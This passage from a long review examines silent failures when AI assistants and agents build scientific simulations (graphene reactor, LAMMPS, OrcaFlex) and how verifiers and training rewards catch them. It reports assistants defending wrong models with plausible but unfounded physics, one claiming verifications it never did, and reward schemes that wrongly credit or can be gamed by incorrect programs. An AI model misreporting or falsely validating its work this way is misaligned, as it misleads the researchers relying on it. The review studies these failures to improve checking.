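where $M$ is the mass of one mole. Claude's code used $1/M$ in place of $M$. For this gas mixture $M$ is about 0.032 kg/mol, so inverting it makes the density about 1,000 times too high. The deposition rate in Claude's model is proportional to the density, so this mistake should speed up deposition. Chiang and He describe the inversion as having that effect in one place and as almost stopping deposition in another, and they do not reconcile the two.

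### The same explanation for every version

Claude defended all three versions with an argument about the Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast flow and diffusion supply the reactants. If the number is small, the reaction is slower than the supply, so the methane concentration should hardly change.

The argument was convincing partly because this is true of the real reactor, and the corrected models also have nearly uniform methane. But a small Damköhler number does not explain why a surface would fill in half a second instead of 90 seconds, and a slow reaction would, if anything, make such fast filling less likely. The argument fitted the correct model as well as each of the wrong ones, so it gave the researcher no reason to believe any particular version.

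When the researcher questioned the fast growth, Claude repeated the argument. After a second prompt it gave a more detailed version, and after a third it framed the argument differently but reached the same conclusion. Chiang and He call this behaviour confident misvalidation. The researcher found the errors only by checking the equations and code term by term.

GPT did something similar in both of its staged runs. In one, an error in the density formula had almost stopped the reaction, so the amount of methane leaving the reactor equalled the amount entering. GPT attributed this to a small Damköhler number. A test with an artificially thick piece of copper revealed the problem.

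The user's inexperience doesn't fully explain this. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz, a particle physicist, describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in that field. Claude gave plausible justifications for results it had not derived and claimed to have verified things it had not. However, it responded well to specific criticism. Schwartz took hours to confirm which part of the central formula was wrong, but Claude corrected it after a prompt named that part. The graphene researcher could say only that the growth looked too fast, so the assistant had to find the cause.

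Experienced developers at Idaho National Laboratory also encountered a missing term. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce a published model of tritium escaping from a ceramic. Radiation creates defects in the ceramic that trap tritium, and heating removes the defects. The original publication was ambiguous about the removal term, so the agent left it out, and the model trapped too much tritium. Automated checks alone did not catch the error, but human review and extensive testing did. The laboratory's quality rules require an independent human reviewer, and Bhave and colleagues do not accept an AI agent as a substitute.

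Newer models may be better at finding such errors. *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gave models small programs that solve textbook equations, some with deliberate defects. When Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged a program invalid, its explanation missed every real defect in 31 per cent of cases, even at its higher reasoning setting. Gemini 3.7 Flash always found at least one. These defects often had obvious effects, such as values growing without limit, whereas the reactor's results were smooth and stable. The models were reviewing programs they had not written, so the experiment does not show whether they would be as critical of their own work.

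### An inlet velocity of 14.6 metres per second

The clearest case of silent drift was in the GPT run without literature, where the gas entered the tube at 14.6 m/s instead of the correct 3.45 m/s.

The correct value takes a few lines to calculate. The three gas flows add up to 100.5 standard cubic centimetres per minute. "Standard" means that this is the volume the gas would occupy at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure. At the reactor's much lower pressure, the same gas takes up far more space:

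$$Q=100.5\times\frac{101{,}325}{106.6}\times\frac{300}{273.15}\approx104{,}900\ \text{cm}^3/\text{min}.$$

This is $1.75\times10^{-3}$ m³/s. The tube has a radius of 1.27 cm, so its cross-section is

$$A=\pi\times0.0127^2\approx5.07\times10^{-4}\ \text{m}^2,$$

and the velocity is $Q/A\approx3.45$ m/s.

Chiang and He do not explain where 14.6 came from, but the same calculation gives exactly that value with the furnace temperature of 1273 K instead of 300 K. If this was the mistake, GPT set the cold inlet to a velocity that would be sensible in the hot part of the tube. The simulated gas would then have sped up about fourfold as it entered the furnace, even though the inlet velocity already included that increase.

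The error passed the Stage 3 criterion, which tests a ratio. A centreline velocity of 29.2 m/s is twice 14.6, just as 6.9 is twice 3.45. The next two criteria also test ratios. Stage 4 compares the velocities of the hot and cold gas, and Stage 5 compares the mass entering with the mass leaving. Multiplying every velocity by 4.2 would leave all these ratios unchanged, so only an independent calculation of the velocity itself could reveal the mistake.

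The researcher found the error at the sixteenth prompt of Stage 6, two prompts after the switch to GPT-5.5, so the newer model may have helped. Chiang and He say it went undetected for 13 prompts, but their own account implies more than 20, since Stage 4 alone took five.

In another example from the same run, GPT swapped the directions along and across the tube in the first three stages, and the researcher had to rebuild the geometry at Stage 6.

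### What the criteria caught

Fixing the criteria in advance did help. At Stage 4, GPT first used the Boussinesq approximation, which treats the gas density as constant except when calculating buoyancy. The approximation is suitable for small temperature differences, not for one of 970 K. A model that uses it cannot show the gas speeding up as its density falls, so it cannot meet the Stage 4 criterion. GPT also left the copper out of one model. The researcher noticed because the velocity lacked the two peaks that flow around the copper should have produced.

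The test without a reaction was the most useful because it has an exact answer that does not depend on anyone's judgement. But Chiang and He list the false methane loss under both Stage 5 and Stage 6, so passing Stage 5 did not rule it out.

The Stage 6 criteria could not detect that the surface was filling too fast, because none of them concerned time. Chiang and He acknowledge this and now recommend calculating the fill time, $\Gamma/J_{\text{dep}}$, first. If the simulated surface fills in less than a tenth of that time, the user should check the equations, units and couplings independently, whatever explanation the assistant gives.

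The 0.3 per cent limit on the methane balance was also too loose to show whether a reaction was taking place. The reaction changes the methane by only about 0.008 per cent, so a surface with no reaction could pass.

Even a criterion fixed in advance can be wrong. Stage 3 requires the centreline velocity to be twice the average, which is correct for a round pipe. But the final models represent the reactor as a flat two-dimensional channel, where the correct ratio is 1.5. If "inlet velocity" means the average, a correct flat model would fail the test.

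Chiang and He also sorted the failures into eight categories, which could serve as a checklist:

| Category | Example from the project |
|---|---|
| Geometry or coordinates | The directions along and across the tube are swapped |
| Missing physics | The self-limiting factor is absent |
| Unsuitable kernel | The advection kernel does not accept a density |
| Form of the equation | The advection term leaves out density |
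| Units or parameters | Carbon has a molar mass of 12 kg instead of 0.012 kg |
| Numerical stability | Large time steps let coverage exceed 1 |
| Coupling between parts | Coverage depends on methane at the inlet instead of at the copper |
| Confident misvalidation | The assistant defends a wrong result with plausible physics |

The other categories describe mistakes, while confident misvalidation describes the assistant's response to a mistake. One error can therefore appear in two categories, as the missing self-limiting factor did. The researcher assigned the categories alone while working, and no independent reviewer checked them.

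### What the literature instructions changed

The four instructions from published research greatly reduced the work in the final stage:

| Measure | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 6 prompts without literature | 23 | 11 |
| Stage 6 prompts with literature | 2 | 4 |
| Reduction in Stage 6 prompts | 91% | 64% |
| Total prompts without literature | 36 | 16 |
| Total prompts with literature | 9 | 10 |

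The share of the researcher's effort spent on debugging also fell, from about 50 to 15 per cent in GPT's final stage, while the share spent on writing equations rose from about 20 to 35 per cent. However, prompt counts don't measure all of the work. Claude's total conversation turns rose from 35 to between 40 and 45 because the researcher and Claude spent longer checking each result.

The comparison probably overstates how much a newcomer to a different problem would benefit. One instruction was to include density in the transport equation, which both assistants left out when they weren't given that instruction. Someone who knew to ask for this would already have avoided much of the difficulty. The same researcher also did all the runs and could have learned from the earlier ones.

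Chiang and He recommend writing such facts as direct instructions, because the assistants followed these more reliably than background information. This is plausible, but they did not test the two styles separately.

The instructions also did not eliminate either kind of failure. Claude still left density out of the diffusion term at Stage 5, and the three reaction models it defended came from the run with literature. GPT, also with literature, dismissed a methane difference of about $10^{-15}$ as normal when unit and density errors had caused it. The evidence on silent drift is weaker because the only case with a prompt count, the wrong inlet velocity, came from a run without literature.

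The study covers one researcher, one reactor and two assistants, so it cannot show how often these failures happen. Chiang and He suggest that GPT is more prone to carrying wrong numbers forward and Claude to defending wrong equations, but each assistant made both kinds of mistake. Their advice to calculate important numbers independently and compare every equation term with its source is therefore sensible for both assistants.

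They also did not calibrate the reaction rates against measured graphene growth. GPT's final models deposit $7.1\times10^{-8}$ moles per square metre per second on bare copper, whereas Claude's deposits about $6.9\times10^{-7}$, almost ten times as much. Both assistants' models met the Stage 6 criteria. They could be equally useful for predicting the temperature or flow in the tube, but they cannot both be right about how long the graphene takes to grow.

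## Molecular simulations that finish with corrupted results

Most of the graphene reactor's silent failures came from wrong equations or wrong inputs. A molecular simulation can also finish without reporting an error after solving the right equations inaccurately. This failure is numerical rather than semantic, and different checks catch it.

Molecular dynamics simulates the motion of individual atoms. A model called a force field gives the force on each atom from the positions of the others. The program uses these forces to move every atom forward by a short time step, then recalculates the forces and repeats, often millions of times. A time step is usually a few femtoseconds (fs, millionths of a billionth of a second) or less. The recorded motion is called a trajectory, and most quantities of interest, such as density, are averages over it. Many simulations also use a thermostat, an algorithm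 that adjusts the atoms' velocities to keep the average temperature at a chosen value.

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Paimon, an agent for molecular simulations. One language model plans the work from the user's request and a written procedure, then passes each step to another model that specialises in a particular program, such as the molecular dynamics code LAMMPS. An "annotator" model marks the relevant parts of the LAMMPS manual, and two "critic" models review the work.

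### Benign, loud and silent errors

Park and colleagues sort errors by how much damage they do and how easily somebody would notice. A benign error is a small departure from the procedure that leaves the result usable. A loud error crashes the simulation or produces an obviously absurd result. With a silent error, the simulation finishes and the data look plausible but are wrong. Their example is a user who asks for a time step of 2 fs:

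| Time step used | Type of error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fs | Benign | The simulation takes longer but remains valid |
| 3 fs | Silent | The simulation finishes with the wrong thermodynamics |
| 10 fs | Loud | The simulation crashes immediately |

The 1 fs step does not match the specification but still meets the requirement, so a tool that compared the file with the request word for word would wrongly flag it as an error.

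Whether an error is loud can depend on how the simulation is checked. Park and colleagues also count a temperature of 3000 K instead of 300 K as loud, because the results are clearly unphysical. But such a simulation could run to the end, and an agent that checks only for a normal exit would miss the error.

### Why 3 femtoseconds can run and 10 cannot

The time-step example is an illustration, not a measurement, but a short calculation supports it. The fastest motions in most molecular simulations are the vibrations of hydrogen atoms, which take about 10 fs. Treat one of them as a weight on a spring with period $T$ and frequency $\omega=2\pi/T$. The Verlet method, the usual way to move atoms forward, calculates each position from the previous two:

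$$x_{n+1}=2x_n-x_{n-1}-\omega^2\Delta t^2\,x_n.$$

Suppose each step multiplies the displacement by a factor $\lambda$. Substituting $x_n=\lambda^n$ gives

$$\lambda+\frac{1}{\lambda}=2-\omega^2\Delta t^2.$$

The vibration stays bounded only while the right-hand side is above −2, which requires $\Delta t<2/\omega=T/\pi$. *Stabilization of Ab Initio Molecular Dynamics Simulations at Large Time Steps* (Tsuchida, 2014) gives the same limit. For a period of 10 fs, the limit is 3.2 fs, so a 3 fs step is just stable. With a 10 fs step, $\lambda$ is about −37, and the atom's displacement grows about 37-fold at every step until the program fails.

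Surviving is not the same as being accurate. A real spring has equal amounts of kinetic and potential energy on average. Under the Verlet method, the ratio is instead

$$\frac{\langle\text{potential}\rangle}{\langle\text{kinetic}\rangle}=\frac{1}{1-\omega^2\Delta t^2/4}.$$

| Time step | Simulated period (should be 10 fs) | Potential energy divided by kinetic (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fs | 9.8 fs | 1.1 |
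| 2 fs | 9.2 fs | 1.7 |
| 3 fs | 7.7 fs | 9.0 |

Programs calculate temperature from kinetic energy alone, so a thermostat would hold the reported temperature at its target while this vibration stored nine times too much potential energy. The lecture notes *Molecular Dynamics* (2023) recommend 10 to 20 steps per vibration, or 5 as a practical minimum, which means a time step of 0.5 to 2 fs.

Many simulations of water avoid the problem by making the molecules rigid, so that their bonds cannot vibrate, and then use a 2 fs step. Asthagiri and Beck (2023), in *Equilibration between Translational and Rotational Modes in Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, found that some fast motion remains, because hydrogen is so light that rotations also change within about 10 fs. They simulated rigid water with steps from 0.5 to 3 fs, and only at 0.5 fs did the molecules' rotation and translation have the same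 temperature, as they should. The entropy change when water makes room for a small cavity was −12.8 cal/(mol K) at 0.5 fs but −18.6 at 2 fs.

The error also shifts the temperature at which water is densest. In *Equipartition and the temperature of maximum density of TIP4/2005 water* (Asthagiri, Pinheiro dos Santos and Beck, 2025), short time steps give 277 K, which matches experiment, while 2 fs steps give 273 K and 4 fs steps give 269 K. With one commonly used thermostat, the average temperature stayed within 0.02 K of its setting. An earlier study with a 2 fs step had reported 277 K with an uncertainty of 3 K, so its result appeared to agree with experiment.

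For rigid water, then, the 2 fs that the user requested in Park and colleagues' example could itself be a silent error.

### A sound trajectory with the wrong analysis

A simulation can also go wrong after the atoms have moved correctly. In one of Paimon's test tasks, an agent had to write a LAMMPS script that measures how far lithium ions travel through a battery electrolyte. The quantity is the mean-squared displacement,

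$$\text{MSD}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\mathbf d_i(t)|^2,$$

where $\mathbf d_i$ is how far ion $i$ has moved from its starting point and $N$ is the number of ions. The faster this grows, the higher the diffusivity.

LAMMPS has an option called "com" that subtracts the drift of the centre of mass. According to LAMMPS's *compute msd command* page, this is the centre of mass of the selected atoms. The agent had selected the lithium ions, so the option subtracted the ions' own average movement $\bar{\mathbf d}$ instead of the drift of the whole liquid:

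$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i|\mathbf d_i-\bar{\mathbf d}|^2=\text{MSD}-|\bar{\mathbf d}|^2.$$

If the ions move independently, the last term averages $\text{MSD}/N$. A box of 1,000 atoms with one mole of salt per kilogram of dimethyl carbonate, a common battery solvent, holds about seven lithium ions. The diffusivity would then be about 14 per cent too low, which is easy to mistake for statistical noise. With a thousand ions, the error would be only 0.1 per cent and probably harmless.

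Park and colleagues suggest that the wording of the task caused the mistake. The agent's instructions were to remove the momentum of the whole system's centre of mass, a different operation with a similar name. Without the annotator, 99 of 100 scripts misused the option, while 66 of 100 passed with it.

Other analyses depend more on judgement. One example in *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) is finding the temperature at which a material turns glassy. The analyst fits two straight lines to a plot of density against temperature and finds where they cross, so the answer depends on which temperatures each line covers. The MDGYM benchmark has 169 molecular simulation problems. On the hard ones, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced an answer in 25 per cent of attempts and a correct answer in 4 per cent.

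### The same request thirty times

Language models can give a different script each time they receive the same request, so one good run says little about the next. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, had eight models write ten LAMMPS scripts for each of three tasks:

| Task | Scripts that ran, out of 80 | Correct as written |
|---|---|---|
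| Hold an aluminium crystal at room temperature | 67 | 58 |
| Heat a nickel crystal until it melts | 57 | 23 |
| Fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target | 13 | 1 |

The middle column includes scripts that ran only after the researchers replaced the force field with a dummy. A single model could also be inconsistent, as when GPT-5.5 wrote four correct scripts in ten attempts at the nickel task.

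Park and colleagues went further and ran a whole project 30 times. Paimon had to mix an electrolyte, bring it to the right density, simulate it and calculate the lithium diffusivity, which took about 12 hours of GPU time per run. They then repeated the experiment with a single GPT-5 agent that had the same written procedure and tools:

| | Correct or benign errors only | Loud error | Silent error |
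|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Single agent | 17 | 1 | 12 |

Four of Paimon's 26 acceptable runs had benign errors. Thirty runs of one workflow give only a rough estimate, and Paimon's true rate of silent errors on this task could be from about 5 to 30 per cent. Park and colleagues also warn that they did not try to maximise the single agent's performance. Still, loud errors were rare in both versions, so a user who waited for something to look wrong would have missed nearly all the bad results.

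Some of the variation came from a borderline decision about whether to extend the simulation. The procedure called for a longer simulation if a straight-line fit to the displacement data had $R^2$ below 0.97, and in seven runs the first fit fell slightly short. Paimon extended three of these simulations. In three others, it reported the unconverged diffusivity with a warning, which Park and colleagues counted as benign. In the last, it gave no warning, which they counted as silent. The request for a "quick" simulation may have influenced these decisions.

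In another LAMMPS task, on heat conduction, the agent often left out an option that the heat-flow calculation needs. Adding the annotator raised the share of correct scripts from 42 to 72 per cent, and adding the critics as well raised it to 95 per cent. The critics caught the omission by comparing the script with the manual.

### Whether only the script reveals a silent error

A user can test whether a time step is too long by halving it and seeing whether the quantity of interest changes, much as engineers refine a mesh. In the spring example, halving the step changes the energy ratio from 9.0 to 1.3. The 3 fs time step is therefore an exception to Park and colleagues' claim that silent errors leave no trace in the output, so only someone who inspects the script can catch them.

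*Testing for physical validity in molecular simulations* (Merz and Shirts, 2018) provides software for two related tests, neither of which involves reading the script for mistakes. In a simulation without a thermostat, the total energy should fluctuate slightly around a constant value, and halving the time step should reduce the fluctuations to a quarter of their size. The software can also compare the temperatures of rotational and translational motion, the test that exposed the problem with rigid water.

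Energy drift is a less reliable sign. The textbook *Path Integral Methods in Atomistic Modelling* (Ceriotti, Manolopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows the total energy of simulated water drifting when the step is too long. In *Competitive Solvation of the Imidazolium Cation by Water and Methanol* (2014), a simulation with a step of only 2 fs conserved energy poorly because the bonds to hydrogen could vibrate. But the spring in the earlier example has no long-term drift even at 3 fs, because the Verlet method exactly conserves a slightly different energy. A thermostat can also keep a bad simulation stable by removing the excess heat. *Canonical sampling through velocity-rescaling* (2008) therefore tracks a corrected energy that accounts for what the thermostat adds and removes. In its test of a simple fluid with a 40 fs step, the simulation remained stable while the corrected energy drifted.

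A reviewer who only reads the script can also miss the time-step error. If the user asked for rigid water and a 2 fs step, the script matches the request, and only a run with a shorter step shows the problem. Checking the script too literally against the request can also raise false alarms. In one of Holbrook and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 started the aluminium atoms at 600 K for a simulation at 300 K, and the expert reviewer accepted the script. Starting at 600 K is sensible for a perfect crystal, because about half the initial kinetic energy soon becomes potential energy.

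The "com" mistake is closer to the boundary between numerical error and semantic misalignment. Halving the time step would not help, since the trajectory is fine. But the user can detect the mistake by repeating the analysis on a single ion, whose displacement is always zero because the ion is its own centre of mass. A LAMMPS user found this by accident in the forum thread *compute msd for single oxygen atom in metal surface*. Someone replied that zero was the expected output and that the option is mainly for simulations of flowing material. The program had correctly calculated a quantity the user did not want, so the zero counts as an error only for somebody who knows which displacement they need.

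No numerical test would reveal that a numerically sound simulation used the wrong material or temperature. Suppose the user wants lithium diffusivity in dimethyl carbonate at 298 K, but the script specifies diethyl carbonate at 348 K. Halving the time step leaves the diffusivity unchanged and shrinks the energy fluctuations fourfold, as it should, and the rotational and translational temperatures agree. Merz and Shirts's software compares the simulated temperature with the target in the simulation's own settings, so 348 K passes. Reading the script doesn't reveal the error unless the reader knows what the user requested.

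Holbrook and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a tool that checks a script's syntax and runs its first few steps. The model's script for the niobium impact passed every automated stage, but the simulated system was 3.3 times too large in each direction, which gave it 36 times the intended volume. They propose that future tools monitor energy, momentum, temperature and pressure, partly because such checks need no setup for each request. These checks would catch many unstable simulations but would miss this error, because an oversized block of niobium conserves energy as well as one of the right size.

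Paimon also once left disorder out of a crystal structure. Park and colleagues gave it a published article and asked it to reproduce the lithium diffusivity of a solid electrolyte that contains sulphur and chlorine. In this material, some of the sulphur and chlorine ions occupy each other's sites, but Paimon's structure was perfectly ordered. The user, who knew about the disorder, pointed out the omission, and Paimon corrected the structure.

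## Offshore engineering programs checked against the task

An automated check can detect a wrong material or temperature only if it contains the requested values. In *OceanCoder*, Xue, He and colleagues (2026) built such checks for OrcaFlex, a commercial program that simulates equipment at sea. Engineers use it to model moorings that hold a vessel in place, risers (pipes between the seabed and the surface), and operations such as lowering a load to the seabed.

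OceanCoder, a version of the small open language model Qwen3-8B, turns a written task into a Python program that builds an OrcaFlex model, runs the analyses and extracts the results. It gets one attempt at each task and cannot repair its work. A verifier then decides whether the program did what the task required. Xue and colleagues used these verdicts to score and train OceanCoder.

### Inputs, process and outputs

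The verifier first opens the model file that the program saved and checks settings such as dimensions, line properties, connections, loads and restraints against the task. Song and colleagues' tool similarly compares an input file's equations with a contract. A saved model has the advantage of recording the settings the solver used, including defaults that the program did not specify. Such a check could have exposed the compressible fluids in JutulGPT's reservoir if compressibility had been on the list of settings to compare.

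The next layer checks that the program completed the required analyses. A static task needs a solved equilibrium, a dynamic task needs the full simulated period, and a lowering operation needs every prescribed stage. The duct simulation that stopped at iteration 145 of 500 would have failed this check.

The output layer recomputes the requested quantities from the saved results where it can. It compares them with the numbers the program reported and with those from a checked OrcaFlex reference simulation of the same task. The program must report the right quantity, at the right position along a line and over the right period. OceanCoder completes a task only if its program passes every check that applies.

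### A payload that landed early

In one task, two winch-controlled lines lower a 65-tonne payload onto the seabed. After its first stage of training, OceanCoder wrote a program that ran normally and exported all the required files. But it had changed the properties of the lines:

| | Task or reference | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Line diameter | 70 mm | 55 mm |
| Line mass | 18 kg/m | 11 kg/m |
| Axial stiffness | 210 MN | 120 MN |
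| First seabed contact | 36.013 s | 35.083 s |
| Peak contact force | 75.6 kN | 103.8 kN |
| Deepest penetration | 59 mm | 90 mm |

The payload touched the seabed 0.930 seconds too early, and the tolerance was 0.010 seconds.

A rough calculation suggests that stretching explains most of this error. The payload has a volume of 24 m³, so it weighs about 396 kN in seawater, or 198 kN per line. A line of length $L$ under tension $F$ stretches by $FL/EA$, where $EA$ is the axial stiffness. For a 75-metre line, the longest lifting line in the training tasks, the correct and incorrect stiffnesses give

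$$\frac{198\times75}{210{,}000}\approx0.071\ \text{m},\qquad\frac{198\times75}{120{,}000}\approx0.124\ \text{m}.$$

The payload therefore hangs about 5 cm too low. In the reference simulation, it was 32 mm above the seabed half a second before contact, so it was descending at about 6 cm per second. At that speed, it takes about 0.8 seconds to descend 5 cm.

A contact time of 35.083 seconds does not look suspicious, because it is only 2.6 per cent too early and would have passed the 5 per cent tolerance that Xue and colleagues use for forces. They based their much tighter limit for contact time on numerical accuracy. In a similar task, changing the time step moved the contact time by up to 0.0055 seconds, so a difference of 0.93 seconds must have another cause. Although a hundredth of a second would hardly matter to a ship's crew, a contact force that is 37 per cent too high would matter to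 an engineer designing the payload's base.

The input check can detect this mistake without a reference simulation, because the task states the line properties.

### A force with the wrong sign

When a moored vessel drifts, its lines pull it back, so the restoring force measured along the direction of drift should be negative. In another task, the correct value was −607.23 kN but the program output +607.23 kN, which would mean the mooring was pushing the vessel further away.

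The program had built the model correctly, so it passed every input check. Only a check on the output could catch its mistake, which came later, when it extracted the force. The LAMMPS script had made a similar mistake when it subtracted the wrong motion from a sound trajectory.

### The audit of 100 programs

Xue and colleagues manually inspected 100 programs from the first stage of training, along with their execution records and results. They judged 48 valid and 52 invalid. Thirty of the invalid programs failed to run, and the other 22 ran but did not complete the task. They then compared these judgements with several automated checks:

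| Check | Invalid programs accepted | Valid programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Execution only | 22 | 0 |
| Execution and model inputs | 6 | 0 |
| Outputs, compared without adjustment | 0 | 13 |
| All three layers | 0 | 0 |

Input checks caught the 16 programs with wrong model settings. Output checks were needed to catch the remaining 6, which had extracted the wrong response.

The audit provides less support for input checks, because comparing outputs alone also rejected every invalid program. A better reason to check inputs is that some outputs barely depend on some of them, just as the steel rod's midpoint temperature barely depends on its conductivity. The tension in a slack mooring line at rest depends mostly on the line's weight and shape. A program could use half the correct axial stiffness and still report nearly the right tension, but the same model would be wrong for a later study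 of the line in waves. Input checks also show which setting is wrong, whereas a wrong contact time could have many causes.

The 13 rejected valid programs show why comparing raw outputs is too strict. Ten of them differed from the reference only in labels with no physical meaning. Two reported an equivalent direction on the other side of north. For example, 359.9° and 0.1° are 0.2° apart, but subtracting them gives 359.8°. The verifier avoids this by converting angles to a common form before comparing them.

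The last program reported a different time for the peak of a vessel's yaw, its rotation about a vertical axis. The vessel hardly rotated, so numerical noise determined when the largest value occurred. The verifier handles such cases by using absolute tolerances for values near zero and ignoring the meaningless labels.

Full agreement on 100 programs is encouraging, but only 22 of them were silent failures. If the verifier missed 12 per cent of such failures, it would still have about a 6 per cent chance of catching all 22. None of the 11 sampled programs for tasks based on real engineering projects ran, so the audit does not show how well the verifier detects silent failures in those tasks.

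### Turning the checks into a reward

OceanCoder's training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate 12,000 verified pairs of tasks and programs. In reinforcement learning, it wrote four programs at a time for each of 150 tasks, and the verifier scored them:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | The program fails a format, syntax or safety check |
| 0.1 | It passes those checks but does not run or deliver usable files |
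| 0.4 | It runs and delivers usable files but fails a requirement check |
| 1 | It passes every check |

Training makes a program more likely if its reward $r_i$ is above the average for its group of four:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}r_j.$$

If the rewards are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, the average is 0.475. Only the last program has an above-average reward, so training discourages the two that ran but did the wrong thing.

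If no program passes, the same rule can encourage a silent failure. With rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the program that ran but failed the requirement gets +0.225, because its reward of 0.4 is that far above the average of the four. This was uncommon, since only 29 of the 1,752 programs used in training scored below 0.4.

The final test had 665 new tasks, and Xue and colleagues repeated it three times for each model:

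| Model | Ran | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 27.52% | 7.82% |
| OceanCoder, supervised stage only | 69.17% | 46.77% |
| OceanCoder, rewards of 0 or 1 only | 67.37% | 46.47% |
| OceanCoder, four reward levels | 70.53% | 51.43% |

First-attempt success rose from 46.77 to 51.43 per cent, while the share of programs that ran rose by less than 1.4 points. Among programs that ran, the share that completed the task therefore rose from 68 to 73 per cent. EasyFoam's revised skills and PhyNiKCE's compatibility rules had produced more working simulations but left the corresponding share almost unchanged. This is some evidence that a reward based on the requirement helps programs complete the task as well as run.

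Partial credit seems to have mattered, because rewards of only 0 or 1 did not improve on the supervised stage. But the three repetitions were only of the test, so chance during training could explain some of the difference between the two reward schemes.

The gains were also mostly limited to familiar tasks with new parameter values, where success rose from 81 to 89 per cent. On tasks that changed the structure, such as giving one section of a line different properties, success rose only from 10.7 to 11.3 per cent. In the first round of testing, 123 of the final model's programs for these structural tasks ran, but 96 of them (78 per cent) were not accepted.

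The comparison with GPT-6 Sol is weak evidence of what a strong simulation agent could do. OceanCoder had trained on thousands of similar tasks, while GPT-6 Sol had one attempt and no feedback from the simulator.

### Training on an incomplete checker

If execution had been the only test, 22 of the 70 audited programs that ran would have received full reward for a wrong simulation. Xue and colleagues did not train a model on execution alone. Their experiment with rewards of 0 or 1 removed partial credit but kept all the requirement checks.

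The closest comparison comes from vehicle routing. In *Beyond Objective Equivalence*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs that plan delivery routes. A common check compares the lowest total cost a program finds with the known answer. A program can pass this check even if it omits a rule, such as the ban on loops that never visit the depot, as long as the best route in the test happens to obey that rule.

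Luo and colleagues therefore tested whether each program accepted a valid route and rejected several routes that each broke one rule. Of 7,347 candidate training programs with the right cost, 550 failed. Most of these had omitted a rule, and the rest had added one that was not in the task.

They then trained one model with the extra test and one without it. The first succeeded on 93 per cent of benchmark tasks and the second on 89 per cent. Even without the extra test, reinforcement learning had raised the second model's score from 85.57 per cent. The benchmark counts a program as correct if it gets the right cost, so it can miss the errors that the extra test detects, and the true difference could be larger than four points.

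A checker can also cover every requirement but combine the results badly. Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PhyCAD*, trained models to design steel parts that must stay within limits on size, mass, stress and bending. For one model, they report these results:

| Training | Valid shape | All requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 90.07% | 21.76% |
| Reward for geometry only | 95.29% | 22.86% |
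| All scores added together | 98.40% | 18.80% |
| Reward that ranks designs by how many stages of checking they pass | 98.55% | 39.49% |

The geometry reward, which ignored stress and bending, barely increased the number of acceptable parts. Adding all the scores together reduced that number, although more of the designs were valid shapes. With the combined score, a design could make up for failing one requirement by doing well on others. OceanCoder's reward limits this problem by giving any program that fails a requirement check a score of at most 0.4.

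Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scientific Modeling*, gave wrong answers more credit when they trained models to write programs that simulate buildings in earthquakes. A program that ran and reported the building's natural vibration period received at least 0.7 of the 1 point available for execution, however wrong the period was. They did not compare this reward with a stricter one, so its effect is unknown. Their benchmark also checked compliance with design rules by searching the output for words such as "pass", which a program could print without checking anything.

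Rewarding wrong programs during training does not always do the model much harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained coding models with either a short set of tests or a much fuller one. In the main experiment, about 48 per cent of the rewarded programs that failed the fuller tests were genuinely wrong. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions of the model ended only 0.20 points apart on new tasks. The models were small and trained for only 400 steps, so the result may not hold for larger models or longer training. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), other studies disagree about whether training amplifies such errors or is robust to them.

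A rising training reward does not prove that a model is getting better at the intended task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that the reward can rise while performance on that task falls, because the model produces more errors that the checker accepts. The reward can also mislead when the checker is accurate. In one experiment in *OraclePhys* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a finite-element solver graded a model's answers about steel frames. The reward rose from 0.80 to 0.93, but accuracy on most tests with new frames did not measurably improve.

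OceanCoder's rise to 51.43 per cent is better evidence because it comes from new tasks. However, the same criteria determined both the training reward and the test score. If they don't detect some kind of mistake, OceanCoder could have learned to make it more often without lowering its score. The manual audit cannot rule this out, because it covered programs generated before the reinforcement learning. A second audit of programs from the final model would help check for this.

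### Tasks with known parameters

The verifier works because Xue and colleagues know exactly what each training task requires. They began with ten expert-designed cases in each of 12 categories, then varied the parameters within engineering limits. For example, a line must be long enough to reach between its two ends. The task description and the reference program take their values from the same record, so if the record gives a water depth of 100 metres and a line length of 200 metres, those numbers appear in both.

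Each category also needs its own rules. The rules for the lowering task define first contact as the moment when the gap between payload and seabed reaches zero, confirmed by a contact force over the next 0.05 seconds, and require the peak force to occur within the following two seconds. Extending the method to another kind of operation means writing new cases, parameter limits and rules.

An engineer's own request comes with no such record. Xue and colleagues based 76 test tasks on published projects and technical documents, but they first turned each source into a complete numerical specification. The test therefore skips the step of turning a request into a specification, which is where the hospital robots' priority rule went wrong.

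With a correct written specification, parts of the method would work without a reference simulation. A user needs only the specification and the saved model to compare a line diameter of 55 mm with the required 70 mm, and only the definition of the restoring force and the saved results to recompute that force. A user could therefore have caught both the early landing and the wrong sign in a task that nobody had simulated before.

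A program that passes the checks has solved the specified numerical problem, but Xue and colleagues acknowledge that this does not validate its predictions for conditions at sea. Their references also come from OrcaFlex, so if OrcaFlex modeled a particular seabed badly, the program and the reference would contain the same error.

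## Language and vision models as judges of finished simulations

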